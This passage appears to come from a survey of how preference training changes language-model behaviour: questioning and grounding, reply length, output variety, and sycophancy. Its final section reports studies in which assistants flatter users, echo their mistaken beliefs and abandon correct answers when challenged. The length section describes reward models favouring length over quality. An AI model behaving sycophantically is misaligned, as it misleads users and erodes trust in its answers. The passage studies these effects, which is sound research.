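Because only the training stage differs between these checkpoints, the decline is much better evidence about preference optimisation than a comparison between OpenAI's models. However, a correlation measures how steady a decline is, not how large, and the ten checkpoints are not independent because they come from one run. The Archangel models, which other researchers released to compare training methods, provide a second comparison. They include versions of Llama 7B trained with SFT alone, with SFT and DPO, and with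 SFT and PPO, on human preferences. Each cell below gives the base rate on emotional support, then κ. The κ for people is the agreement between the recruited counsellors.

| Act | People | Mistral, SFT | Mistral, DPO | Llama, SFT | Llama, DPO | Llama, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up question | 27.9%; 0.36 | 20.0%; 0.18 | 16.0%; 0.15 | 15.2%; 0.19 | 11.2%; 0.12 | 12.1%; 0.13 |
| Acknowledgement | 12.9%; 0.30 | 12.1%; 0.27 | 19.1%; 0.19 | 16.7%; 0.29 | 16.1%; 0.18 | 14.1%; 0.20 |
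| Clarifying question | 3.1%; 0.48 | 0.5%; 0.12 | 0.9%; 0.10 | 2.2%; 0.14 | 2.1%; 0.05 | 2.6%; 0.07 |

Follow-up questions became rarer in all three comparisons, by about a fifth to a quarter, but acknowledgements and clarifying questions did not always decline. After DPO, Mistral acknowledged in 19.1% of its turns, up from 12.1% and well above the human rate, and it asked clarifying questions about twice as often as before. Its share of grounding turns, counting all three acts, rose from 33% to 36%. Llama asked more clarifying questions after PPO. Shaikh and colleagues conclude that preference optimisation reduces grounding acts regardless of the model or algorithm, but their figures do not support so broad a claim.

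Agreement with people, however, fell in every row. On the Llama models it dropped by 39% on average after PPO and by more than 40% after DPO, while the base rates fell by only 7% and 12%. The decline in how well the models placed these acts is therefore a separate finding from the decline in how often they used them, and a more consistent one. The Mistral model acknowledged its users more often but at less suitable moments, which a developer who tracked only frequency would have missed.

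The covariance rule applies to each context separately, so it allows the overall rate of acknowledgement to rise while κ falls. This would happen if the reward favoured an acknowledging turn regardless of what the user had just said, because training would then add acknowledgements everywhere, including where a human supporter would have asked something. No one has checked whether this happened to Mistral.

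The evidence on clarifying questions is limited, because they make up only about 34 of the roughly 1,100 supporter turns in the emotional-support sample. For the Llama model, the fall in κ from 0.14 to 0.05 after DPO would correspond to the human supporter and the model both asking for clarification in about two turns instead of five. The decline in acknowledgements and follow-up questions is based on many more turns, although for Mistral the confidence intervals before and after DPO overlap for those acts too.

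In the Llama models, most of the difference from people in asking follow-up and clarifying questions arose before preference optimisation. The base model asked follow-up questions in 15.6% of turns, so about three quarters of the gap between people and the DPO model was there before any tuning. For clarifying questions, the base model matched the human rate at 3.0%, and most of the later drop came with SFT.

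### Questions in the preference data

The researchers looked for a cause in the training data by searching for assistant replies that contained any question. In UltraFeedback, 13.77% of the preferred replies contained one, compared with 18.35% of the dispreferred replies. With so many pairs, this difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. In UltraChat, the SFT data, only 11.83% of samples contained a question.

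These percentages imply that when only one of the two replies contained a question, that reply won at most 43% of the time, and less often if in some pairs both replies contained one. This is a milder preference against questions than in the earlier worked example, where they lost 62% of the time, but it is in the direction the theory requires.

The count doesn't show why replies with questions lost. It includes rhetorical questions and closing offers of further help, which are not grounding acts. Replies with questions may also have been worse for other reasons, such as vagueness. The covariance rule applies whatever the reason, but anyone who wants to fix the problem needs to know it, because penalising vagueness and penalising questions call for different corrections. The count also can't explain why clarifying questions and acknowledgements increased.

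As a simple first remedy, Shaikh and colleagues instructed GPT-3.5 to ask clarifying questions when needed, ask follow-up questions, acknowledge what the person said, and not overdo any of these. Follow-up questions rose too far, from 10.8% of turns to 42.3%, one and a half times the human supporters' rate. Acknowledgements rose from 1.1% to 2.5%, still far below the human rate. The model now asked some clarifying questions, but their timing matched that of the human ones slightly less often than would be expected by chance.

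The researchers conclude that prompting alone is unlikely to close the gap. This seems a little harsh for follow-up questions, where agreement more than doubled, from a κ of 0.12 to 0.26. That is higher than any other model they tested and not very far below the 0.36 that counsellors reached with each other. But the instruction improved the placement of only one of the three acts, and it made the model ask far too many questions.

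### Judging a reply by what follows

In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspect that raters prefer replies without questions because of the way developers collect votes. For example, a user's question might mention "football", which can mean two different sports. One reply assumes a sport and answers, while the other asks which sport the user means. A rater who sees only these two replies compares a complete answer with no answer, because the value of the question appears one exchange later, after the vote.

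If this explanation is right, judging replies by the answers they eventually lead to should reverse the effect. Zhang and colleagues simulated users who typed the same words but wanted different answers. When the model asked a clarifying question, each user replied according to what they wanted, and the model then answered each of them. The preferred reply was the one that led the most users to the answer they wanted. Ties went to the direct answer, so that the model would not learn to ask needlessly.

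They tested this on short factual questions, 1,172 of them ambiguous and 788 not, with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. In one experiment the models always asked a clarifying question first, and only the method for choosing the better question differed. One version was trained on rankings from a standard reward model, which had itself been trained on 3.8 million single-turn preferences, and another on rankings based on simulated outcomes. The outcome-trained versions scored 4.4 to 5.6 points higher on F1, which here measures the overlap between the answers users received and the answers they wanted. For Llama 3, training on the standard reward model's rankings did no better than supervised fine-tuning alone (30.9 against 31.5), whereas training on outcomes reached 36.5.

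That experiment concerns which question to ask. A second one let the models choose between asking and answering, which bears directly on the rate.

| Model | Asks, after SFT | Asks, after DPO on outcomes | F1 after SFT | F1 after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 12% | 56% | 21.3 | 24.3 |
| Llama 3 | 40% | 57% | 28.2 | 29.1 |
| Gemma | 43% | 61% | 20.3 | 24.6 |

DPO made all three models ask more questions, so the algorithm itself does not suppress them. Whether a model learns to ask more or less depends on the preferences used in training. The experiment lacks a matching control, a model given the same choice but trained on single-turn votes. It therefore shows that judging responses by their outcomes can raise the rate of asking, but not that judging them too early is what lowers it elsewhere.

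The models learned less about when to ask. For Llama 2, the researchers compared the model's own choices with asking equally often at random. F1 was only slightly higher when the model chose (24.3) than when the choice was random (23.4). The model's choices matched human labels of which questions were ambiguous in 53.7% of cases, against 52.1% for random choices. A separate classifier trained to predict when clarification would help matched the labels better, at 59.0%, but gave a slightly lower F1 than the model's own choices, at 23.9. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that their model asks when it can use the reply, which is a reasonable aim but differs from recognising ambiguity.

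The simulated users may also have given away answers. When Llama 2 always asked a clarifying question, its score on unambiguous questions rose from 25.4 to 38.3, even though there was nothing to clarify. The simulated user knew the right answer. The researchers discarded its replies that contained the answer word for word, but the remaining replies could still have contained strong hints.

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, extended the idea to longer conversations and other tasks. They score a reply m by simulating how the conversation might continue and averaging a reward for the whole of it:

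multi-turn reward( m ) = average over simulated continuations of R( conversation so far, m, continuation )

The reward R is a score for the finished task plus a language model's rating of how engaging the conversation was, minus a penalty for the amount of text. GPT-4o-mini simulates the user, and the simulation runs only a few turns ahead to limit computation.

Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on document writing, programming problems and mathematics problems. Their baseline was the same model prompted to ask questions. Averaged over the three tasks, training improved task performance by 18.5% and the rating for interactivity by 46.3%. These are relative gains from a low start. With the best version for each task, the share of working programs rose from 11% to 14% and the share of correct mathematics answers from 12.5% to 16.5%. The gain in interactivity is less surprising because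 a similar rating was part of the reward.

Their more informative experiment varied only how many turns ahead the reward was computed. On the document task, a reward based on the immediate reply did worse than the same kind of reward computed one, two or three turns ahead, even when the immediate version included the efficiency and engagement terms. A programming request illustrates why. One reply contained code based on unconfirmed assumptions, and the other asked about them. A rating of immediate helpfulness favoured the code. A score for the task gave both replies zero, because the code was wrong and the question contained no code. When the simulation ran two turns ahead, the question scored much higher.

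Wu and colleagues tested the programming-trained version of this model on an unrelated set of reading questions, some of them ambiguous. It asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, compared with 16% for the untrained model, and on 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%. The difference between the two rates grew from about 7 to 25 percentage points, so the model got better at telling when to ask, but it also made many more unnecessary requests. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, asked on 15% of the ambiguous questions and 4% of the clear ones.

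### Rewarding the question itself

A reward for the end of a conversation gives a model little guidance about which of its questions helped. *STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) rewarded questions by how much they revealed about the user. GPT-4 received a task, such as recommending a book, and a description of a fictional person, and wrote an ideal answer for that person. A smaller model, Mistral 7B Instruct, received only the task and had to learn about the person by asking questions. Another model played the person. For each pairing of task and person, the researchers simulated ten conversations of up to three questions and kept the one after which the original Mistral model assigned the highest probability to the ideal answer. They trained Mistral on the questions in the selected conversations, then repeated the process.

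After two rounds, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's final answers to the original's on 72% of tasks. When other models played the person, the best win rates were 65% and 62%, so some of the skill was specific to the partner used in training.

Training on the questions alone made the model's answers worse, because it lost the ability to answer and kept producing questions. The researchers prevented this by also training it on its own answers. In another test, the original model wrote the final answers to conversations that the trained model had conducted. The win rate over the original's own conversations was then only 57% after two rounds and 50% after three. Much of the 72% win rate therefore came from making better use of what the person had said, and a smaller part from better questions. Every conversation in the experiment began with questions, so it provides no evidence about when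 a model should ask them.

Dou and Liu (2025), in *TO-GATE*, kept this set-up but used DPO, with the best of the ten conversations as the preferred example and the worst as the rejected one. They chose DPO because, they argue, training only on good conversations never discourages irrelevant questions. They report a 9.32% improvement over earlier methods. DPO is used here to improve a model's questions, although it is also the method under which Mistral's agreement with people declined.

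Two papers refine what counts as a useful question. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) rewards each question separately, by how much it increases the likelihood of the correct answer. A frozen model computes this likelihood, so the reward doesn't drift as the model in training changes. *When and What to Ask* (2026) removes information from a complete request and lists what is missing, and a judge records which of the missing items the model's questions covered. It also inserts false claims into some requests, so that the model has to correct the user as well as ask questions.

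*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) rewards a model for recovering details of the user's intent. It compares several conversations that start from the same request and rewards each only for what it recovers beyond the group's average, so details that anyone could guess from the request earn no reward. It also trains the model with a simulated user who may stop replying at any time, which should teach the model to ask its most valuable question first.

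A model may stop asking questions even when the reward covers the whole conversation. In *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026), a model has to work out which object a speaker means, and some cases require two or three questions. One method learned to ask in every ambiguous case and in no clear one, and earned a reward of 0.938. In one of the runs with GRPO, the model stopped asking a second question after about 8,000 training episodes. By the end, it answered after a single question in 84% of the cases that required two or three. ArCHer, a reinforcement learning method for conversations of several turns, asked the right number of questions in 65% of the two-question cases and 34% of the three-question cases, compared with 89% and 67% for plain SFT. So reinforcement learning can reduce questioning even when the reward is not at fault, at least where a second question helps only after a third.

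### How often an assistant should ask

The human rate may not be the right target for an assistant, especially here. The supporters were crowdworkers in arranged conversations, and logs of real conversations may show different needs. If two counsellors agree with a κ of only 0.36, there is also no single correct place for a follow-up question.

Shaikh and colleagues concede that an assistant that always checked its understanding would be irritating, that assuming common ground may do no harm in casual chat, and that a stream of questions can draw private information out of people who are looking for support. They base their argument on settings such as therapy and teaching, where a wrong assumption can do harm. Comparing an assistant with the human rate is useful there for spotting possible problems, but how often an assistant should ask depends on how its questions affect the person answering.

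In *CollabLLM*, Wu and colleagues had 201 people write a document with one of three assistants. Those who worked with the trained model were 17.6% more satisfied than the baseline users and spent 10.4% less time than those with the untrained model. Asking more questions did not help by itself. People whose model was only instructed to ask questions took the most time, and one complained that it kept asking the same things. One user of the trained model also objected to repeating information they had already given.

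Measuring satisfaction does not show whether people notice mistakes. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) controlled answer quality in an experiment with 180 participants. Each participant made three everyday decisions with fixed requirements, such as choosing a smart lock or an apartment. The assistant asked half of the participants two questions about their preferences before answering, and answered the other half straight away. All answers consisted of paragraphs the researchers had prepared. One of the three answers met every requirement, and the other two each broke one.

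| Outcome | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent reading the answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Satisfaction (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Felt a need to double-check (out of 7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| Accepted a correct answer unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a flawed answer unchanged | 39% | 52% |

With the questions, participants felt better understood and had to ask for changes to suit their preferences less often (11% of answers against 19%). But they also accepted more answers, both good and flawed. They were no worse at telling the two apart, since the difference in acceptance between good and flawed answers was 22 points without questions and 24 points with them.

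Participants accepted 60% of the answers with a mistake on a topic the assistant had asked about, but only 43% of the answers with a mistake on another topic. As an example of the second kind, in the smart lock task the assistant might ask whether the participant wanted to install the lock themselves, then recommend a self-installation lock that would take two weeks to arrive when the participant needed it within one.

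Zheng and colleagues offer two explanations that their design can't separate. Discussing a topic may make it feel settled, or the answer may look better because it follows the preference the participant has just expressed. Participants had also already thought about the options, which may explain some of the faster reading. The stakes were low, and the study covered only mistakes that a reader could find by checking the answer against the list of requirements.

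Because the researchers fixed the share of flawed answers, the study leaves out the main benefit of asking, which is that the assistant should make fewer mistakes. If people accept 52% of flawed answers after questions and 39% without them, asking has to prevent more than about a quarter of the flawed answers for users to accept fewer of them. Questions that remove an ambiguity may well achieve that, but questions about taste, like the ones in this study, would not prevent a flaw such as a missed deadline.

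Most of the training methods above compare the final answer with a known correct one, so they don't reward a question for making the user less careful. A developer who instead rewarded user satisfaction at the end of a conversation, or answers that users accept unchanged, would reward questions partly for that effect. In this experiment, asking two questions raised the acceptance of flawed answers by 13 points and of correct answers by 15.

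## Training experiments on length and variety

The covariance rule also applies to a reply's length in tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes. If longer replies to a prompt tend to earn higher rewards, preference optimisation should lengthen the average reply. Early RLHF researchers noticed this lengthening but mostly dismissed it as an artefact of PPO. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the gain in reward came from anything other than longer replies.

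### How much of the reward is length

The experiments used PPO to train Llama 7B on three preference datasets. WebGPT contains human votes on long answers to general questions, and Stack contains technical answers ranked by upvotes. RLCD contains assistant conversations in which a language model wrote both a good reply and a deliberately worse one.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length after SFT (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
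| Mean length after PPO (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Rise in reward | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Rise in reward at equal length | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Share of the rise at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

To measure how much reward rose at equal length, the researchers sorted both models' replies into bins 20 tokens wide. They compared the average reward before and after PPO within each bin, then averaged the differences, giving more weight to bins with more replies. On WebGPT, the average reward within bins barely changed, as would be expected if PPO only made replies longer.

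The 2% figure is uncertain because few WebGPT replies after PPO were as short as the earlier ones, which left little to compare. In a second run, a KL penalty three times as strong kept the average reply to 120 tokens, and the share at equal length was 15%. The Stack figure probably understates the effect of length, because those replies were already near the maximum length when PPO began.

Singhal and colleagues then removed the reward model altogether and trained with a reward that depended only on length:

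reward = 1 − | length / L − 1 |

The length-based reward is highest when a reply has exactly the target number of tokens, which was 156 for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. Language-model judges preferred policies trained with this reward to the SFT models in 56%, 59% and 64% of comparisons, respectively. They preferred policies trained with the learned reward models to the SFT models in 58%, 58% and 63%.

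To test whether the judges simply preferred long replies, the researchers drew eight replies from the SFT model and submitted the longest. On WebGPT these averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of comparisons, whereas the policy trained on length averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. RLCD showed the same pattern, though on Stack picking the longest reply worked about as well as training. So on two of the datasets, training for length improved something besides length. The researchers suspect this is due to the KL penalty. A policy can lengthen its replies by repeating itself, but repetition takes it far from the SFT model, so the penalty makes adding detail a better way to reach the target length. Without the penalty, the trained policy's win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD.

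If rewarding length alone produces a model that beats the SFT model just as well as one trained with a reward model, then beating the SFT model is weak evidence that the reward model has learned what a good answer is.

### Where the preference for length came from

The preference data favoured longer replies only mildly. Always picking the longer reply would match 55.7% of the WebGPT votes, 59.6% of the Stack votes and 63.1% of the RLCD preferences. In the reward models trained on these datasets, reward correlated strongly with length. Among eight replies to the same prompt, the correlation was 0.55 on Stack, 0.67 on RLCD and 0.72 on WebGPT, the dataset with the mildest imbalance.

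To find the reason, Singhal and colleagues tracked the reward models' predictions during training. On most pairs, the models never became confident either way. They became confident mainly on pairs where the longer reply had won, and their confident mistakes were mostly on pairs where the shorter reply had won. Length is easy to learn, so the models rely on it when quality is too hard to learn from the votes. These reward models were far from the ideal one, whose reward gap equals the raters' tilt. The one for WebGPT predicted only 61.5% of votes correctly.

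PPO does not lengthen replies by itself. Short refusals are usually harmless, and the scores of a reward model trained on preferences for harmless replies had a correlation of about −0.3 with length. Training with PPO against this reward model did not make replies longer.

Four of the remedies tested changed PPO: a stronger KL penalty, rescaled rewards, a penalty for length, and dropping long replies from the updates. Every run that worked still produced longer replies than the SFT model, and penalising length or dropping long replies often stopped the reward from rising at all. On WebGPT, rescaling the reward held replies to 128 tokens instead of 230. The judges were almost evenly split between the two versions, so the extra hundred tokens added nothing they valued. On Stack and RLCD, rescaling made replies worse in the judges' view.

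Changing the preference data sometimes had a larger effect. The researchers discarded pairs until the longer reply won as often as the shorter one at every difference in length. On Stack, this removed the correlation between reward and length. The policy's replies averaged 148 tokens, below the SFT average of 203, and the judges preferred them to those of standard PPO in 57% of comparisons. But on WebGPT the balanced reward model was barely better than chance, and on RLCD the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62, so no remedy worked on all three datasets.

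### Why DPO lengthens replies too

DPO lengthened replies on the same data, from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT, 203 to 248 on Stack and 59 to 68 on RLCD, even though it uses no separate reward model. One reason is that DPO is designed to reach the same optimal policy as RLHF. If raters favour longer replies, DPO's implicit reward is higher for them too.

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) points out that DPO's loss also encourages verbosity when preferred replies are systematically longer. A reply's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so raising each token's by 0.01 adds 3 to the total for a 300-token reply but only 1 for a 100-token reply. Raising the probability of a long preferred reply is therefore an easy way to reduce the loss. SimPO, a variant of DPO, uses the average per token instead, which removes the advantage of having more tokens but not any preference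 for length in the votes.

DPO still lengthens replies on recent data. In *BA-DPO* (2026), plain DPO on MultiPref, a set of human votes, made replies 96 tokens longer in a model with 0.5 billion parameters and 68 tokens longer in one with 8 billion. R-DPO, which adds a length penalty, removed 77% to 89% of the increase but left the policy slightly favouring the shorter reply in held-out pairs. SamPO, which counts the same number of tokens from each reply, made the increase 38% larger in the small model and 7% larger in the big one. SamPO is meant to correct the bias from summing over tokens, so its failure suggests that the votes were the main cause of the longer replies on this dataset.

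It is unclear whether the shorter replies were better. For the 8-billion-parameter models, the judge's scores rose with reply length, from 4.9 for the untrained policy to 6.7 for SamPO. A lower score might therefore mean a worse reply or just a shorter one.

Longer replies can also be preferred for good reason. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes earlier work which argues that they win comparisons mainly because they contain more information. But it also describes work in which RLHF-trained models wrote out needless calculations for trivial problems and made errors in them. The bias can also favour shorter answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that several newer reward models picked the correct answer less often when it was the longer one.

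### Variety for one prompt and across prompts

Preference optimisation also affects how much a model's replies differ from each other. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) compared three policies built on Llama 7B: an SFT model, best-of-16 with a reward model, and the same SFT model after PPO. They tested each policy on summarising Reddit posts and following instructions.

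They distinguished two kinds of variety. If D is a measure of how varied a set of texts is, then

per-prompt variety = average over 500 prompts of D( 16 replies to that prompt )

across-prompt variety = D( one reply to each of the 500 prompts )

A model with low per-prompt variety gives nearly the same summary each time it is given the same post. A model with low across-prompt variety writes similar summaries of different posts, for instance by using the same style. The researchers used three versions of the variety measure D. The first counts distinct word sequences, with a correction for length. The second is 1 minus the average similarity of the texts' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. The third rises when sentences from different replies contradict each other and falls when one implies another.

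On summaries, RLHF produced much less variety than SFT among outputs for the same prompt, in both wording and meaning. The loss of variety across prompts was small. Best-of-16 used the same reward model, but its variety across prompts was as high as SFT's or higher, so the reward model alone can't explain RLHF's loss there. None of the policies differed meaningfully on the contradiction measure.

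GPT-4 rated the quality of RLHF's outputs above SFT's, both on the kind of prompts used in training and on unfamiliar ones. To generalise better, RLHF would also have to lose less quality than SFT when the prompts change. On summaries, all three policies lost about the same amount when they moved from Reddit posts to news articles. RLHF lost much less than SFT only on the hardest test, which used instructions with several steps that build on one another.

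Kirk and colleagues conclude that generalisation and variety are inherently in tension. Better generalisation and lower variety could plausibly share a cause, but no single task in the study shows both. In summarisation, RLHF reduced variety without reducing the drop in performance on new prompts. In instruction following, it reduced that drop, but initial tests found no meaningful difference in variety. The researchers suspect that their variety measures, designed for short texts, fail on long replies, and RLHF had also lengthened the replies.

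Much of the loss of variety happens before preference optimisation. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) had the open 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model continue poems at successive stages of its training. They scored variety as 100% minus the average similarity of the outputs' embeddings. The score was 45.4% for the base model, 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO. SFT accounts for about 70% of the total fall, and DPO then nearly halved the remaining variety. The stages may also reduce different kinds of variety. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* found that SFT and reward-based training differ in how they affect the variety of next-token predictions and the variety of whole outputs.

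### Two causes of narrowing

Even if every reward is correct, the reweighting formula makes responses better on average but less varied. Suppose a model tells ten jokes about coffee equally often, and one is better, with a reward 1 higher than the rest. (These numbers are invented, like those below.) The model tells the better joke 23% of the time at β = 1 and 86% of the time at β = 4. Someone who asks twice at β = 4 hears the same joke both times in 74% of cases, up from 10% before training.

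This cause reduces variety only when some jokes have higher rewards than others. The other nine jokes have equal rewards, so they stay as likely as each other. If all ten were equally good, a correct reward would not change the model's variety.

Zhang and colleagues propose a cause that operates even then. Psychologists have long known that people like text that is familiar and easy to process. If raters do too, the reward contains a term for how typical a reply is. Taking the starting policy's log-probability as the measure of typicality,

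reward = true quality + α × log π₀(y | x)

where α is the strength of the typicality bias. (A noise term that depends only on the prompt cancels out.) With this reward, the ideal policy is proportional to

π₀(y | x)^γ × exp( β × true quality ), where γ = 1 + αβ

When replies are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them, so training raises each reply's starting probability to the power γ and rescales. If a model tells two equally good jokes 60% and 40% of the time, training with γ = 2 raises the more common joke's share to 69%, and γ = 5 raises it to 88%. This resembles lowering the sampling temperature, the setting that controls how strongly a model favours its most likely words.

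The researchers compared 6,874 pairs of replies from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each reply for correctness and overall helpfulness. The two replies in each pair had the same correctness rating. The reply to which a base model assigned a higher probability tended to get the higher helpfulness rating, with an estimated α of 0.57 ± 0.07 using one base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 using another.

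That is good evidence that α is positive in these ratings, with two reservations. Equally correct replies can still differ in clarity, and clear writing may also be more probable, so some of the estimate could reflect quality rather than familiarity. The estimates also use the average log-probability per token, but the formula uses the total for the whole reply. The total falls with every added token, so a bias towards a high total would make replies shorter, contrary to the length experiments. The per-token version is more believable, but then the formula holds only among replies of similar length, and the 0.57 can't be used directly to calculate γ.

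Neither cause explains one result from Kirk and colleagues. In theory, a strong enough KL penalty should restore the SFT model's variety. When they strengthened the penalty, quality fell as expected, but per-prompt variety also fell. PPO, which often ends up far from the ideal policy, may itself make replies less varied.

### Asking for several replies at once

If training has only made typical replies more likely, the model should still be able to produce less typical ones. Zhang and colleagues tried to recover these with a prompting method they call verbalized sampling. For example, the user asks for five jokes about coffee with the probability of each, instead of asking for one joke. Zhang and colleagues reason that the most likely response to a request for one joke is the most typical joke, while the most likely response to a request for a distribution is a range of jokes similar to the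 range in the training text.

This prompting method made poems, stories and jokes 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as ordinary prompting did, as measured by the variety score. With Tulu 3 after DPO, it kept about two thirds of the base model's variety, while ordinary prompting kept less than a quarter. Larger models gained more variety. Quality dropped somewhat in smaller models, but not with a version of the method that had the model reason step by step first.

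The method also made simulated conversations more realistic. Models played people whom a persuader asked to donate to charity. When the models generated several candidate replies at each turn, their resistance and changes of mind were more like those of real donors, and their donations were closer to the amounts in the human data.

To measure how much the probabilities add to just asking for five outputs, the study had people rate how different the two outputs in each pair were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

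| | One at a time | List of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Asking for a list brought nearly all of the gain for jokes, but most of the gain for poems and stories came from asking for probabilities as well. On simple questions with many correct answers, *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that adding the request for probabilities had no consistent benefit over simply asking for all the answers. With up to 50 answers, it raised Llama 8B's coverage of the correct answers from 88.6% to 89.8% but lowered GPT-4o's from 89.8% to 84.3%.

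All these prompts work only if a user, or a program acting for the user, knows that variety is missing and asks for it, so someone who simply asks for one joke still gets the typical one.

### Similarity between models

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested whether users can get a different answer by switching to another company's model. They gave 100 open-ended requests from real chat logs to more than 70 models and drew 50 replies to each request from each model. Within a single model, the average similarity of the replies to a request was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked to describe a line of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our", and two Qwen models produced the same motto word for word.

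A similarity of 0.8 is hard to interpret unless we know how similar replies with different ideas are. Jiang and colleagues used replies to unrelated prompts as a reference, which score between 0.1 and 0.2, though they note that this only indicates the scale. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) compared replies to the same prompt that expressed different ideas. Their median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of pairs exceeded 0.8. Two models with an average similarity of 0.71 may therefore have given replies with quite different ideas to the same request. The original same-prompt pairs still exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some effect remained. Neither group collected human replies to the same requests, so the human level of similarity is unknown.

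The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is a request for a metaphor about time, where the replies appeared to form two groups, time as a river and time as a weaver. When Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the request with 15 newer models, 80.5% of replies mentioned a river and 13.6% a weaver, and there were many rarer images. Time was also among the least varied of the twelve topics they tried, so the example exaggerates how much models converge in general.

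These results do not show that preference optimisation caused the similarity. Jiang and colleagues compared finished models with each other, not with their own earlier stages. The models learned from overlapping web text, in which the river is a very old metaphor, and some may have trained on synthetic data generated by others. Jiang and colleagues suggest both as possible explanations but leave the question open.

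Preference optimisation could well contribute to the similarity between models. If two base models each choose a river as their image 60% of the time and a weaver otherwise, they choose the same image in 52% of cases. Typicality bias with γ = 5 would raise that to 79%, because it pushes both models towards the image they already choose more often. But two base models that chose rivers more often would reach the same figure without any such training. Researchers would have to measure similarity between models at the base, SFT and preference-optimised stages to distinguish these explanations.

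### When less variety is better

Many questions should get the same answer every time, such as those about the boiling point of ethanol, a dosage or a legal deadline. A developer who raised variety across all requests would cause more errors on these questions.

Even on factual questions, losing variety is welcome only if the answer that remains is correct, and the two causes of narrowing differ in this respect. Reweighting with a correct reward makes the right answer more likely, however rare it was at the start. Typicality bias favours familiar answers, whether or not they are right. If the reward does not otherwise separate the right answer from a popular misconception, then with γ = 5 a right answer that starts at 60% rises to 88%, but one that starts at 40% falls to 12%.

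How many requests call for variety depends on the definition. When Jiang and colleagues had GPT-4o sort short English queries from chat logs, it classed 26,070 as open to several valid answers and 8,817 as having only one. The open-ended group makes up about three quarters of the total, but it includes requests to explain a concept or teach a skill, where a user probably wants one good answer and never sees the others. About 15% of the open-ended queries asked for brainstorming, where variety is most clearly useful.

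Open preference datasets lean towards questions of fact. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, labelled the prompts in four general-purpose datasets used for DPO. Requests for information made up 37% to 51% of each dataset, while brainstorming and role play usually made up 2% to 6% each. A model that learns to settle on one answer for factual questions, where this helps, could carry the habit over to requests for ideas. Testing this conjecture would require varying the mixture of prompts while holding the rest of the training fixed.

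Counting every difference as variety can also mislead on creative tasks. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* counts only differences among outputs that are good enough to use. By this measure, a model that writes five different, readable stories offers more variety than one that writes ten different stories, only two of them readable. The study found that preference-tuned models lose variety in vocabulary and sentence structure, but such a model can still give a writer more usable ideas if fewer of its drafts are bad.

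## Training experiments on agreement and expressed confidence

A model can repeat a common misconception instead of giving the right answer, and this is more likely when the user states the misconception. For example, a user might ask whether muscle turns into fat without exercise and add that they think it does, and the model might agree instead of correcting them. Researchers have tested for this sycophancy both in finished assistants and at successive stages of training.

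### Early tests of agreement

*Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez, Ringer and colleagues, 2022) tested models with multiple-choice questions. A simulated user introduced themselves, revealed a view on politics, philosophy or language-processing research, and asked for the model's answer. Larger models matched the user's view more often. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) summarises the result: large models already agreed with the user before RLHF, and RLHF neither increased nor removed this agreement. It also describes a 2023 rerun of the language-processing research questions on OpenAI's base models by a blogger, nostalgebraist, who found little or no agreement in those models and clear agreement only in later instruction-tuned models.

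An answer can agree with an opinion without being wrong, so Sharma, Tong and colleagues added tasks in which agreement could be checked against the facts (*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, 2023). They tested Claude 1.3, Claude 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2.

| Task | What the user adds | What the assistants did |
|---|---|---|
| Comment on an argument, a poem or a solution | That they like or dislike it | Gave more praise if the user liked it and more criticism if not |
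| Answer a factual question | A wrong answer, offered tentatively | Lost up to 27% in accuracy (Llama 2) |
| Answer, then face a challenge | "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" | Changed between 32% (GPT-4) and 86% (Claude 1.3) of their answers |
| Analyse a famous poem | The wrong poet's name | Often repeated the name, though they could identify the real poet |

In one case, a user gave Claude 2 an argument that the sun looks white from space because sunlight contains all colours. The model praised the accurate premise when the user said they liked the argument, but called the same premise flawed when the user said they disliked it.

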